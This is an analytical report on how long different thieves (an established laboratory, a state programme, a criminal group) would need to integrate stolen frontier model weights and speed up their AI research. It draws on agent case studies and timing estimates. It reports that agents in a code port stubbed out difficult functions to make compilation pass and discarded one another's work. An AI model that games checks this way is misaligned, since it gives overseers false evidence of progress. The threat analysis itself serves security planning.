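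These results may not generalise far. Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the core team had also publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they acknowledge that this could have affected their choices. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex failed in much the same way, so OpenClaw was probably not the main problem. But a thief would presumably steal a stronger model than Opus 4.8. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research.

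### Can people keep up?

Experienced researchers also have to help with work that eventually succeeds. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that when its agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours, over half of those tasks involved at least one human intervention. An AI program classified the sessions, and the analysis excluded those with an uncertain outcome. The figure covers about six months, during which OpenAI's models improved, so its latest ones may need less help.

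Suppose an agent completes four such tasks a day, and half of them need one ten-minute intervention. A researcher working eight hours could then look after 24 agents but do nothing else. A thousand agents would occupy 42 researchers. Ten minutes is a guess, and a researcher who doesn't know the project well could take much longer.

Studies of ordinary programming show what happens when output grows faster than the number of people checking it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double their number of *pull requests*, proposed code changes that a colleague would normally check.

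The average rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total volume grew 3.1 times, but the number of people acting as reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company increasingly left the checking to AI:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
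| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Code quality did not obviously suffer. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss some defects and failures, as well as code that becomes harder to maintain.

Developers chose when to start using AI, so the study can't show exactly how much of the increase AI caused. The most cautious of the main estimates is a factor of 1.46. The company also encouraged AI use and set no spending limit, so other firms might gain less.

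The estimated effect was about 1.5 times after three months of use and 2 times after nine. This matters to a thief because it suggests that people took a while to learn to use the tools well, although the tools were improving too. Researchers at an established laboratory would have less to learn, because they already work with agents.

More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to compare AI users with similar non-users. Autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together increased the number of *commits*, or saved changes, by as much as 180%, but the number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. Quartz (2026) reports an even smaller rise in releases, 20%, alongside 741% more lines of code.

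*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* attributes the difference to human bottlenecks later in the process. By Amdahl's law, making one part of the work 2.8 times faster would speed up the whole by 1.3 times if that part were about 36% of the total. This comparison is loose because commits vary in how much work they contain. The developers also weren't randomly assigned to use AI, and releasing software differs from finishing an experiment. Still, the result makes it unlikely that a thief's research would speed up as much as their coding.

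An organisation can choose to do less human review, though, so it is not a fixed limit. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human comments per line. It quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Bodkin and colleagues are arguing for a new kind of audit, so they have reason to emphasise such examples, but the company that He and colleagues studied also moved towards less human review.

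A thief could also use model output that no person has read, from the first day. This would be riskier for a state programme than for a leading developer, which has built up automated tests over years to catch faults that people would miss by not reading the output. The state programme might have only public tests. It also couldn't quickly train more reviewers. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well, and were worse at finding faults, than those who learned without AI.

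### Research that checks itself

Many results in AI research can be checked with little human judgement. If a change to a training program is supposed to reduce the model's prediction error, the thief can run the training and measure the error. The thief can let agents try thousands of changes and keep the ones that work, even if nobody understands why they work.

Agents are already good at this kind of research. Kirgis and colleagues list several examples. In one, by Prime Intellect, agents beat a human baseline at training a small language model quickly. In another, Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch, an agent repeatedly edits a short training program and tests whether the error falls.

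Luck can make a useless change look good, but more computing power largely solves this problem. Suppose agents propose 1,000 changes, of which 100 help. If 80% of the useful changes and 5% of the others pass a test, that leaves 80 good changes and 45 bad ones. Repeating the test on those 125 with new random starting points leaves 64 good changes and about two bad ones. This requires only 12.5% more runs and cuts the share of bad changes among those that pass from 36% to about 3%.

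This works only if the errors are due to chance. If the test questions have leaked into the training data, or the grading program rewards the wrong thing, a bad change will pass every time. Automatic checks therefore cover some kinds of research much better than others:

| Kind of research | Automatic check | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Making training or serving faster | Measure the speed and compare the results | Whether small differences in the results matter |
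| Changing the architecture or training settings | Measure the error on text kept out of training | Whether the gain will last in a larger model |
| Choosing training data | Train on each version and run fixed tests | Whether the tests measure the right skills and stay secret |
| Building new training environments | Run the grading program on known good and bad answers | Whether it can be fooled by answers nobody thought of |
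| Explaining how models behave | Rerun the analysis | Whether the question matters and the evidence answers it |

Outsiders don't know how much of a leading developer's research falls into each row. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that progress may not depend on the open-ended research their agents failed at. If most progress comes from thousands of small, measurable improvements, a shortage of experienced reviewers would slow a thief much less than the rejected papers suggest.

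A state programme short of experts could also set most of its agents to making training and serving faster, where clear measurements can replace some of the expert judgement it lacks. Improvements to the models themselves would be harder to judge, because a programme without records of earlier experiments would have to use its own chips to test which gains carry over to larger models.

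## Using the stolen model to build its own environment

A model that can automate research is also good at software engineering, and a thief can run many copies of it at once. Most of what the thief leaves behind at the developer is software, so the thief could have the stolen model write replacements. If the model can do in days what would take people a year, many of the delays described so far would shrink, and old evidence about factories and lasers would be a poor guide to them. Several projects in 2026 moved about that fast, but people had given the model a lot to work with.

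### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a widely used program that runs and packages software written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used Claude to *port* it, which means rewriting it in another programming language. Sumner chose Rust because it prevents many of the memory faults that kept causing crashes. He now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

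The original had 535,496 lines of code in 1,448 files. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate typical passages, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. After a trial on three files, he ran up to 64 agents at once. One agent translated each file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them.

According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days. None of the code worked at first. After Sumner's agents resolved some circular dependencies, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which took roughly another 12 hours to fix. When the automated tests first ran on the project's test servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later only 23 failed, and by day 11 every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and chip. Getting the translated code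 to work therefore took more than half of the time.

The model's output would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner, who works for the company that sells the model, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, which would make the port about 33 times faster in calendar time.

The port also wasn't finished on day 11. It introduced 19 known faults that the tests had missed, and the team later fixed them all. Anthropic began shipping it inside Claude Code on 17 June, about six weeks after the work started. A thief who wanted software only for internal research could probably start using it sooner.

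Sumner had two things that a thief rebuilding the developer's private software would lack: the original program, which showed the agents exactly what each part should do, and a set of tests with over a million individual checks. The tests were written in a third language, so the same ones worked on both versions.

Rebuilding a program without a set of tests is easier than rebuilding it without the original. Anthropic's guide to such projects describes how another employee, Mike Krieger, ported an internal tool from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. Claude wrote a script that ran seven realistic scenarios on both versions and compared the results. Krieger ran the whole translation three times, discarding the first two results and improving the instructions after each. Claude then designed more tests and ran them on four consecutive nights, so the project probably took longer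 than the weekend. At every stage, the old program's output was the standard for judging the new version.

For some jobs, a thief does have working software to adapt or check against. An established laboratory has its own codebase, and anyone can download public serving software for Nvidia chips and check a version for other chips against it. The two ports are therefore good evidence that a thief could adapt existing software quickly, but weaker evidence that it could quickly rebuild private software that nobody in its organisation has seen.

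### Faster training code and quicker repairs

Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

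Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and public training software has already had years of tuning, so a thief's training runs wouldn't necessarily become 52 times faster. The comparison between the model and a person is more informative. It suggests that a state programme with few specialists could let the model find efficient settings for the programme's own chips, which might otherwise take its engineers weeks. The programme would need working code to start from and checks strict enough to stop the model from gaining speed by skipping part of the calculation.

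Models can also help when training software breaks. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little more than some text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time and traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option in about two hours. The company says this would normally take two to three days, so Claude was 8 to 12 times faster if those are eight-hour days.

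This is a single success that Anthropic chose to publish. The company also reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of its most open-ended programming sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another copy of Claude judged which sessions succeeded. The crashing jobs had worked before the upgrade, so Claude could compare them with a working version. A state programme's first large training run may never have worked, in which case the stolen model might have no working version to compare it with.

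### Can the model improve its own scaffolding?

In *Meta-Harness* (2026), Lee, Nair and colleagues had an agent improve scaffolds. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, could read the code, scores and complete records of every earlier version. It worked out why attempts had failed and wrote a new version, which the researchers' program then tested. A typical search covered about 60 versions and took a few hours.

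The search produced the scaffold mentioned earlier, which scored 76.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, 18 points above Claude Code. Most of that gain didn't come from the search, because Lee and colleagues started it from two strong public scaffolds, the better of which already scored 74.7%. The search added 1.7 points, or one or two of the test's 89 tasks. It also used the same tasks as the final test, so the new scaffold may be partly fitted to them.

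*Meta-Harness* has better evidence from a simpler problem, sorting texts into categories. The new scaffold averaged 73.1% on nine datasets not used in the search, compared with 70.2% for the best human-designed scaffold. The agent did much worse when it could see only the scores of earlier versions and not the records of their runs, so a thief trying this would need detailed logs.

A successor, *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), also ran its search on all 89 tasks. According to Zhang and colleagues, it raised GPT-5.4's score from 69.7% to 77.0%. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, doubt that such gains come from better scaffolding. They compared this method with simply making five attempts at each task and letting the model pick the best one:

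| Average score of three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Without access to the tests | With access to the tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five attempts with the original scaffold | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| One attempt with the automatically improved scaffold | 67.4% | 69.7% |

The 82.0% is higher partly because the tests themselves picked out the successful attempt. Without the tests, changing the scaffold lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%. The improvements also carried over poorly to new tasks. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites several earlier studies with the same problem.

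Wang and colleagues found much larger gains on ARC-AGI-3, a set of long games with unfamiliar rules, where adapting the scaffold to each game raised scores 80% above those from repeated attempts with a fixed scaffold. A thief's private research tools would also be unfamiliar to a stolen model, so adapting the scaffold might help more with them than on ordinary command-line tasks. However, research often lacks the frequent feedback that games give about whether a move helped.

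Newer methods may transfer better. Li and colleagues, who tested agents on long AI development tasks, let Claude Opus 4.8 revise a scaffold over just four rounds, with three tasks about making software faster. The gains carried over to similar tasks and to another model, but not clearly to other kinds of work. *TransHarness* (2026) ran its search on a separate set of tasks and reports 95.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which is 5.6 points above the score it gives for GPT-6 Astra.

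Even so, a thief would probably gain more from downloading a good scaffold than from having the model invent one. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), the same model solved 24.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks set aside for the final test with a simple starting agent, 60.7% with the best ready-made scaffold, and 33.3% to 43.4% with four others. *TransHarness* notes that a simple scaffold in that benchmark still scored below OpenCode after being improved automatically.

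### Getting help before the model works

Each of these projects started with something that already worked and a way to check the result. A thief would have only some of the same advantages:

| Project | What people supplied in advance | What a thief would have |
|---|---|---|
| Bun port | The original program, its tests and its creator | Originals of its own and public software, but not of the developer's private software |
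| Python tool port | The original program and seven scenarios for comparison | The same as for Bun, though the model could help write tests |
| Training-code task | Working code, a clear goal and correctness checks | Public training code, but it would have to write checks |
| Crashing training jobs | Machines that had worked before, access to them and an engineer | All of these at an established laboratory, perhaps none at a new programme |
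| Meta-Harness | Two strong public scaffolds and 89 scored tasks | Both, since they are public |

All of these projects also used a model that was already running properly, which the thief doesn't have at first. The stolen model can't help with its own serving software until it runs well enough to write and test code. A slightly faulty copy could help, but it might introduce new mistakes while trying to fix the old ones.

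The thief could use other models for these first steps. An established laboratory has its own, and a state programme could use open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which did well in the programming tests by Dan and colleagues and come with instructions and published scores. These models might handle an unusual architecture poorly, but most of the early work is ordinary software engineering. The need for a working model therefore probably delays the thief by days or perhaps a few weeks, rather than the months it would take to do everything by hand.

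No model can look up a fact that only the developer has, and such a gap can go unnoticed. In one of Bun's 19 faults, the port used the number 64 as a stand-in for a larger number in the original. Every test still passed, but Bun could now store only about 270,000 long file names instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Sumner's team could find the right number in the old code, but a thief whose training software contained a similar stand-in would have to discover the problem and then run experiments to find a better value.

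### How much time remains

Amdahl's law, which earlier gave the speed-up of a whole organisation, can also give the time that integration would take with the model's help. Let *T* be the time it would take without help, *a* the share of that time the model can speed up, and *s* how many times faster that share becomes. The new time is

*T*′ = *T*[(1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*].

Suppose integration would take 100 days without the model's help, and the model makes 80% of the work ten times faster. That 80% takes 8 days instead of 80, the rest still takes 20, and the total is 28 days. Further speedups help less and less, because the thief would need 20 days even if the model did its share instantly.

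| Share of the work sped up | Twice as fast | 10 times as fast | 50 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 days | 55 days | 51 days | 50 days |
| 80% | 60 days | 28 days | 21.6 days | 20 days |
| 95% | 52.5 days | 14.5 days | 6.9 days | 5 days |

A tenfold speed-up is believable for well-defined software work, given the Bun port and the crashing jobs. The share of the work that the model can speed up is much less certain, and it matters more. With a tenfold speed-up, raising that share from 80% to 95% saves 13.5 days. Keeping the share at 80% and raising the speed-up to fiftyfold saves only 6.4 days.

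The formula assumes that the thief has a model's help from the start. If the thief needed 15 of the 100 days to get the stolen model running and had no other model to help, the total would be about 39 days instead of 28. If an open-weight model could make 80% of the work in those first 15 days three times faster, the total would be about 31 days.

It also assumes that the jobs happen one after another. A thief could save more time by having technicians repair machines while the model writes code. But some jobs have to wait for others, since nobody can judge a training run before it has produced results.

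### What the model can't speed up

Some of the remaining work is physical. A model can often work out which machine has failed, but a person still has to replace the part. Repairs take little time in a well-run data centre with spares, as Meta's experience with Llama 3 suggests, but they could delay a programme that is still installing its chips.

Long training runs also cause delays, however quickly the model writes code. Prime Intellect, for example, took two months to train INTELLECT-3. If better code made similar work 20% faster, it would still take about 50 days. A laboratory could often avoid this wait by using the stolen model as it is and training it later.

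Decisions are harder to classify, because models can now make some of them. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had made a wrong turn and had models suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

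An experienced team would therefore lose a lot by following the model's advice on every decision. A team that often chose badly might do better with that advice, so a state programme could gain some of the judgement it lacks. However, these decisions were single steps in projects that experienced people had set up. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents that had to direct a whole project dropped the more ambitious ideas too early.

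People still have to prepare and check the work. According to Anthropic's guide, writing and testing the translation rules take the most human time in a port. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output and changing their instructions. When he asked them to make every part of the program compile, for example, they replaced difficult functions with empty ones. He told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds, and the problem stopped within hours. Someone who knew the program less well might have taken longer to notice.

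Deciding how far to trust the stolen model, and which code, data and machines to let it use, could take longer than any of this. The model comes from a competitor and may have habits the thief doesn't know about. Even without harmful intentions, it could cause damage. About two minutes into the main translation of Bun, for example, agents began running commands that set aside or discarded one another's work. Later, demanding tests crashed the machine several times.

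Sumner could change the agents' rules at once and decide by himself when to merge the result. In a secret state programme, a similar change might need approval from security officials who don't understand the software. A model couldn't speed up that approval, though managers who wanted quick results could give it in advance.

### Absorptive capacity that arrives with the theft

Unlike the technologies that Cohen and Levinthal had in mind, a stolen AI model comes with some absorptive capacity. This includes general knowledge of published research and, as the Bun port suggests, a great deal of programming skill. It doesn't include knowledge of the thief's organisation, such as who can approve a large experiment.

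This should make every thief faster, but it needn't bring the slow ones closer to the fast ones. Suppose that an established laboratory has 20 days of integration work and a state programme has 100. These figures are only for illustration. If the model makes 80% of the laboratory's work ten times faster, the laboratory finishes in 5.6 days. The state programme's time depends on what its extra work consists of:

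- If the model can speed up 90% of the work tenfold, the programme needs 19 days, and its time falls from 5 times the laboratory's to 3.4 times.
- If the model can speed up only 60%, the programme needs 46 days, or 8.2 times as long as the laboratory.

The first case is plausible if the programme mainly lacks software, since the model can adapt public software. The second is more likely if the programme lacks reliable machines, experienced reviewers or people who can authorise access. The programme could move closer to the first case by starting with research whose results can be checked automatically.

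## How long integration would take in total

These delays would overlap. Some engineers can write documentation while others get the model running, and a state programme can set up its training software before the stolen model is running. The total time is therefore set by the longest chain of jobs in which each depends on the one before, which project planners call the *critical path*, and it can be much shorter than the time for all the jobs added together.

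### Which jobs have to wait

The table gives a low and a high estimate, in weeks, of how long each job would delay the thief. It isn't a work plan. M marks an estimate based on someone timing the job on a model they hadn't trained, C marks an inference from a comparable case, and A marks an assumption.

| Job | Has to wait for | Established laboratory | State programme | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
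| Running the model correctly | Nothing | 2 (M) to 6 (C) | 4 (C) to 12 (A) | 1 (C) to 8 (A) |
| Preparing scaffolding, documentation and permissions | Nothing | 1 (A) to 4 (A) | 4 (A) to 12 (A) | 1 (A) to 2 (A) |
| Fitting the model to them | Both jobs above | 1 (A) to 2 (A) | 2 (A) to 4 (A) | 1 (A) to 2 (A) |
| Getting training software to work | Nothing | 0 (A) to 4 (A) | 9 (A) to 17 (A) | Does not apply |
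| Setting up tests and review | Nothing | 1 (A) to 4 (A) | 4 (A) to 16 (A) | Does not apply |
| Running experiments until a speed-up shows | All jobs above | 2 (A) to 6 (A) | 4 (A) to 11 (C) | Does not apply |
| Retraining the model on the thief's own work | The experiments | 4 (A) to 9 (M) | 9 (C) to 26 (A) | Does not apply |

Only two of the 34 figures come from measurements, which found that most commercial hosts of gpt-oss-120b took about two weeks to match the best score and that Prime Intellect took two months to retrain another developer's model. Others come from comparable cases. The criminal group's one week is based on the LLaMA leak, and the state programme's 11 weeks of experiments are based on the time METR needed to assess Anthropic's acceleration. The assumptions are rough judgements, and someone else could reasonably halve or double many of them.

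The figures also assume that the thief has enough chips of a kind it knows. A programme that had to train on unfamiliar chips could need months more. The figures already assume help from an open-weight model until the stolen one works, so applying the remaining-time formula to them would count that help twice.

Write *R*, *P*, *F*, *T*, *E* and *X* for the first six jobs, in the order of the table. The integration time is then

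τ = max(max(*R*, *P*) + *F*, *T*, *E*) + *X*.

A fast state programme has the model running and fitted after 6 weeks and its tests ready after 4, but its training software takes 9. The experiments need all of these, so they start after week 9, last 4 weeks and finish after week 13. A slow programme needs 28 weeks. Its six jobs add up to 72 weeks, but some of them run at the same time. An established laboratory needs between 5 and 14 weeks, for jobs that add up to between 7 and 26.

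The state programme's model, training software and tests would each take a similar time to get ready, and integration cannot finish until the slowest is done. If each independently had an even chance of being ready by week 13, the chance that all three were ready by then would be one in eight. The total is therefore more likely to fall in the upper part of the range than the estimates for the individual jobs suggest. This affects a laboratory less if it already has training software and tests.

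### Three kinds of success

How long the thief waits also depends on what counts as success. *First useful output* means the model saves someone work, for example by writing an ordinary program. *Partial research help* means it measurably speeds up the thief's AI research, and integration time ends at this point. *Parity* means it leads as large a share of the thief's research as it did of the developer's.

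| Weeks after the thief obtains the weights | Established laboratory | State programme | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First useful output | Less than 1 to 3 | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 |
| Partial research help | 5 to 14 | 13 to 28 | Does not apply |
| Parity with the developer's use | 9 to 23 | 22 to 54, or never | Does not apply |

The times in the first row are assumptions, guided by the leaked and open-weight models that people had running within days. For the laboratory and the state programme, these times are shorter than the time for running the model correctly, because even a slightly faulty copy can write useful programs. The parity row adds retraining time to the integration time, because the thief finds out from the first experiments what the model still needs to learn. A state programme without enough chips or experienced reviewers might never reach parity.

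A thief's research could speed up before anyone can measure the change. In these estimates, the laboratory would start experiments after 3 to 8 weeks and the state programme after 9 to 17 weeks. Both would spend the remaining weeks collecting enough results to tell a real gain from luck.

### The month in AI 2027

These estimates can be compared with a published scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). In February 2027 of the scenario, a fictional Chinese company, DeepCent, gets hold of Agent-2. Agent-2 is the best model of OpenBrain, a fictional American developer. DeepCent then "scrambles to get Agent-2 running efficiently to start boosting their AI research".

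In a footnote to that passage, Kokotajlo and Lifland describe DeepCent's obstacles. DeepCent has about half of OpenBrain's computing power. Its chips are worse on average and of several kinds, which makes them hard to connect efficiently, and its training code is more complicated, slower and more prone to failure. Kokotajlo and Lifland think solving these problems mostly takes effort and testing, which makes it a great task for Agent-2 itself. "Within a month or so", DeepCent is keeping its chips almost as busy as the American companies do.

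This month is only part of the integration time. It covers how reliably and fully DeepCent uses its chips, which corresponds roughly to running the model and getting training software to work. A month is reasonable for running the model, since it falls within the laboratory's range of 2 to 6 weeks. It looks fast for training, because DeepSeek failed to train on Huawei's chips in 2025. But Agent-2 would be a much better engineer than any model of 2025. In the scenario, it is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and carrying out experiments.

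DeepCent is also about as well placed as a thief could be. Kokotajlo and colleagues suppose that Chinese intelligence has been taking code from OpenBrain for years, so the architecture would be largely familiar. China has begun bringing its best researchers together in a single national effort. Russia, by contrast, has no notable AI project of its own, so the algorithmic secrets its spies routinely obtain from American companies are of little use to it.

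The theory of absorptive capacity would predict this, but a scenario can't confirm the theory, since its writers chose the outcome. Russia also never obtains the weights, so the passage doesn't show how much a state programme without a frontier laboratory could do with a working model. The model might supply some of the skill the programme lacks.

By August 2027, DeepCent has tested and deployed Agent-2 and trained it further. Its AI systems make its algorithmic research 10 times faster, compared with 25 times at OpenBrain, and it still progresses at only half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks computing power. The six months since the theft are slightly longer than the 23 weeks the table gives for a slow laboratory to reach parity. However, the scenario describes only DeepCent's position in August, so the retraining could have finished earlier.

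The theft still helps China a good deal. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, puts China about six months behind until it obtains the weights. In August it is two months behind. Some of that improvement may come from other espionage, since China has also learned about the design of OpenBrain's next model.

Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the thief to get more of the stolen model's benefit. An earlier model, Agent-1, makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster, and they write that stealing it could raise China's research speed by nearly 50%. That requires the model to speed up almost as large a share of the work at DeepCent as at OpenBrain. Their estimate may be roughly right for a laboratory with similar software and experienced staff, but it would be too high for most other thieves.

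### How long the stolen copy stays ahead

A stolen copy stops improving on the day of the theft unless the thief retrains it. Other models keep getting better, and eventually the thief could download one that is just as good. Let *I* be the number of months between the developer's first internal use of the model and its release, and *G* the number of months by which models open to the thief trail the best released ones. An equally good open model then appears *G* + *I* months after the developer began using the original. If the thief takes the model on the first day of internal use and integrates it in τ months, the remaining advantage is

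*G* + *I* − τ.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. The two-month value for *I* is an assumption, though Kokotajlo and Lifland write that release often comes a few months after internal results, partly because of safety testing. With these values, a laboratory that integrates the model in 1.5 months has 4.5 months of advantage left, while a state programme that takes six months has none.

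Delay reduces the thief's total advantage by more than this subtraction suggests, because the copy's lead is largest at the start. The copy is six months ahead of the open models on the day of the theft. If the open models catch up steadily, the total advantage is the area of a triangle, (*G* + *I* − τ)²/2. A thief who needs 1.5 months to start using the model gets 56% of the advantage of one who could use it immediately, and a thief who needs three months gets 25%.

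### Is the open-weight gap really four months?

Epoch AI's estimate of four months may be too low for AI research. It uses Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The average gap on that index was 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, two models that OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The gap also varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

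*How far behind are open models*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, measures the time from when a closed model first reaches a given score to when an open-weight model does. The gap was roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, which are harder for developers to train on. One of the private benchmarks, WeirdML, tests unfamiliar machine-learning programming, so it is closer to AI research than most. The analysts suspect that the gap is even wider on real work. They also warn that the private results may overstate the gap, because testers often access open models through commercial hosts, which may run them badly.

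Results on hacking tasks fall in between. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* tested the later GLM-5.3 and found little sign of further catching up. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, likewise found Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models. Hacking differs from AI research, but both require long chains of steps with tools, so these results are another reason to think that *G* is above four for a research-automating model.

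It isn't clear whether the gap is growing. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so it narrowed on AISI's tasks. The forum analysis found that the gap had widened since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind on 3 December 2026 and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) suggests that the gap could grow to nine months, because Chinese laboratories are losing access to rented chips in Asia and American developers are getting better at preventing distillation.

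Gaps timed in this way show how long open models took to match earlier closed models, but a thief needs to know how long open models will take to match the stolen one. If Chinese laboratories do slow down, open models will take longer to catch up, and a stolen copy will stay useful for longer than the past gaps suggest.

With *I* at two months and a month counted as 4.35 weeks, the integration times estimated above leave these advantages:

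| Thief and integration time | *G* = 3 | *G* = 4 | *G* = 7 | *G* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast laboratory, 1.1 months | 3.9 months | 4.9 months | 7.9 months | 9.9 months |
| Slow laboratory, 3.2 months | 1.8 months | 2.8 months | 5.8 months | 7.8 months |
| Fast state programme, 3.0 months | 2.0 months | 3.0 months | 6.0 months | 8.0 months |
| Slow state programme, 6.4 months | None | None | 2.6 months | 4.6 months |

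### When the formula misleads

The formula assumes that the thief takes the model as soon as the developer starts using it. A thief who takes it on the day of its release loses those *I* months, which leaves *G* − τ. If *G* is four months, a laboratory that needs 1.5 months to integrate the model would have an advantage of 2.5 months instead of 4.5. Selling the model also shortens the advantage. If a criminal group stole the model on the first day but took three months to find a buyer, half of the original six months would be gone before the buyer started integrating it.

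An established laboratory should compare the stolen model with its own next model rather than with open-weight models. If the laboratory trails the best released models by two months, *G* is 2, and it has 2.5 months left after integrating in 1.5 months. If it could buy access to the stolen model on release and use it freely for research, *G* would be close to zero, leaving half a month. *G* would not shrink this way if the developer limited what customers can do, as Anthropic did when it restricted the use of Fable 5 for frontier AI research.

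Other simplifications make the advantage look too short. The thief would also need time to integrate the open-weight model, probably a week or two if its scaffolding was already in place. It could retrain the stolen model, as DeepCent does, to keep it ahead for longer. And whatever the thief discovered while ahead would remain useful afterwards.

When a developer keeps updating its model, the model's internal use has no single start date. OpenBrain, for example, changes Agent-2's weights every day. The formula still works if *I* runs from the day the stolen version was new to the day any developer releases a model as good. But it measures the thief's lead over open models, not how far the thief trails the developer. In the scenario, OpenBrain has Agent-3 by March 2027, so DeepCent gets Agent-2 running efficiently at about the time OpenBrain replaces it.

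The faster the developer's research, the further the thief falls behind during a delay. Agent-2 triples OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, so OpenBrain makes three months' worth of ordinary progress for each month DeepCent spends on integration. At August's 25-fold speed-up, it would make more than two years' worth in a month. These multipliers are speculative. Kokotajlo and colleagues think AI could plausibly improve up to about five times slower or faster during 2027 than they depict.

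### Which inputs matter most

For any particular thief, *G* makes the largest difference. Estimates of *G* run from about 3 to 10 months, and each extra month adds a month of advantage. By comparison, the fast and slow cases for integration time differ by about 2 months for a laboratory and 3.4 months for a state programme. Each extra month of *I* also adds a month of advantage. *I* is zero if the developer releases the model immediately, but could be many months if the developer keeps the model to itself and no competitor can match it.

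The job that most delays integration depends on the thief. A laboratory mostly waits for the model to run correctly, so a week saved there usually takes a week off the total. A state programme mostly waits for its training software. Already having that software working would save only three weeks in the fast case and one in the slow case, because getting the model and tests ready would take almost as long as getting the software ready.

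The final experiments make up 31% to 43% of every total, but almost nothing is known about how long they would take. Their length depends on how much the stolen model helps, since a small gain takes longer to detect than a large one.
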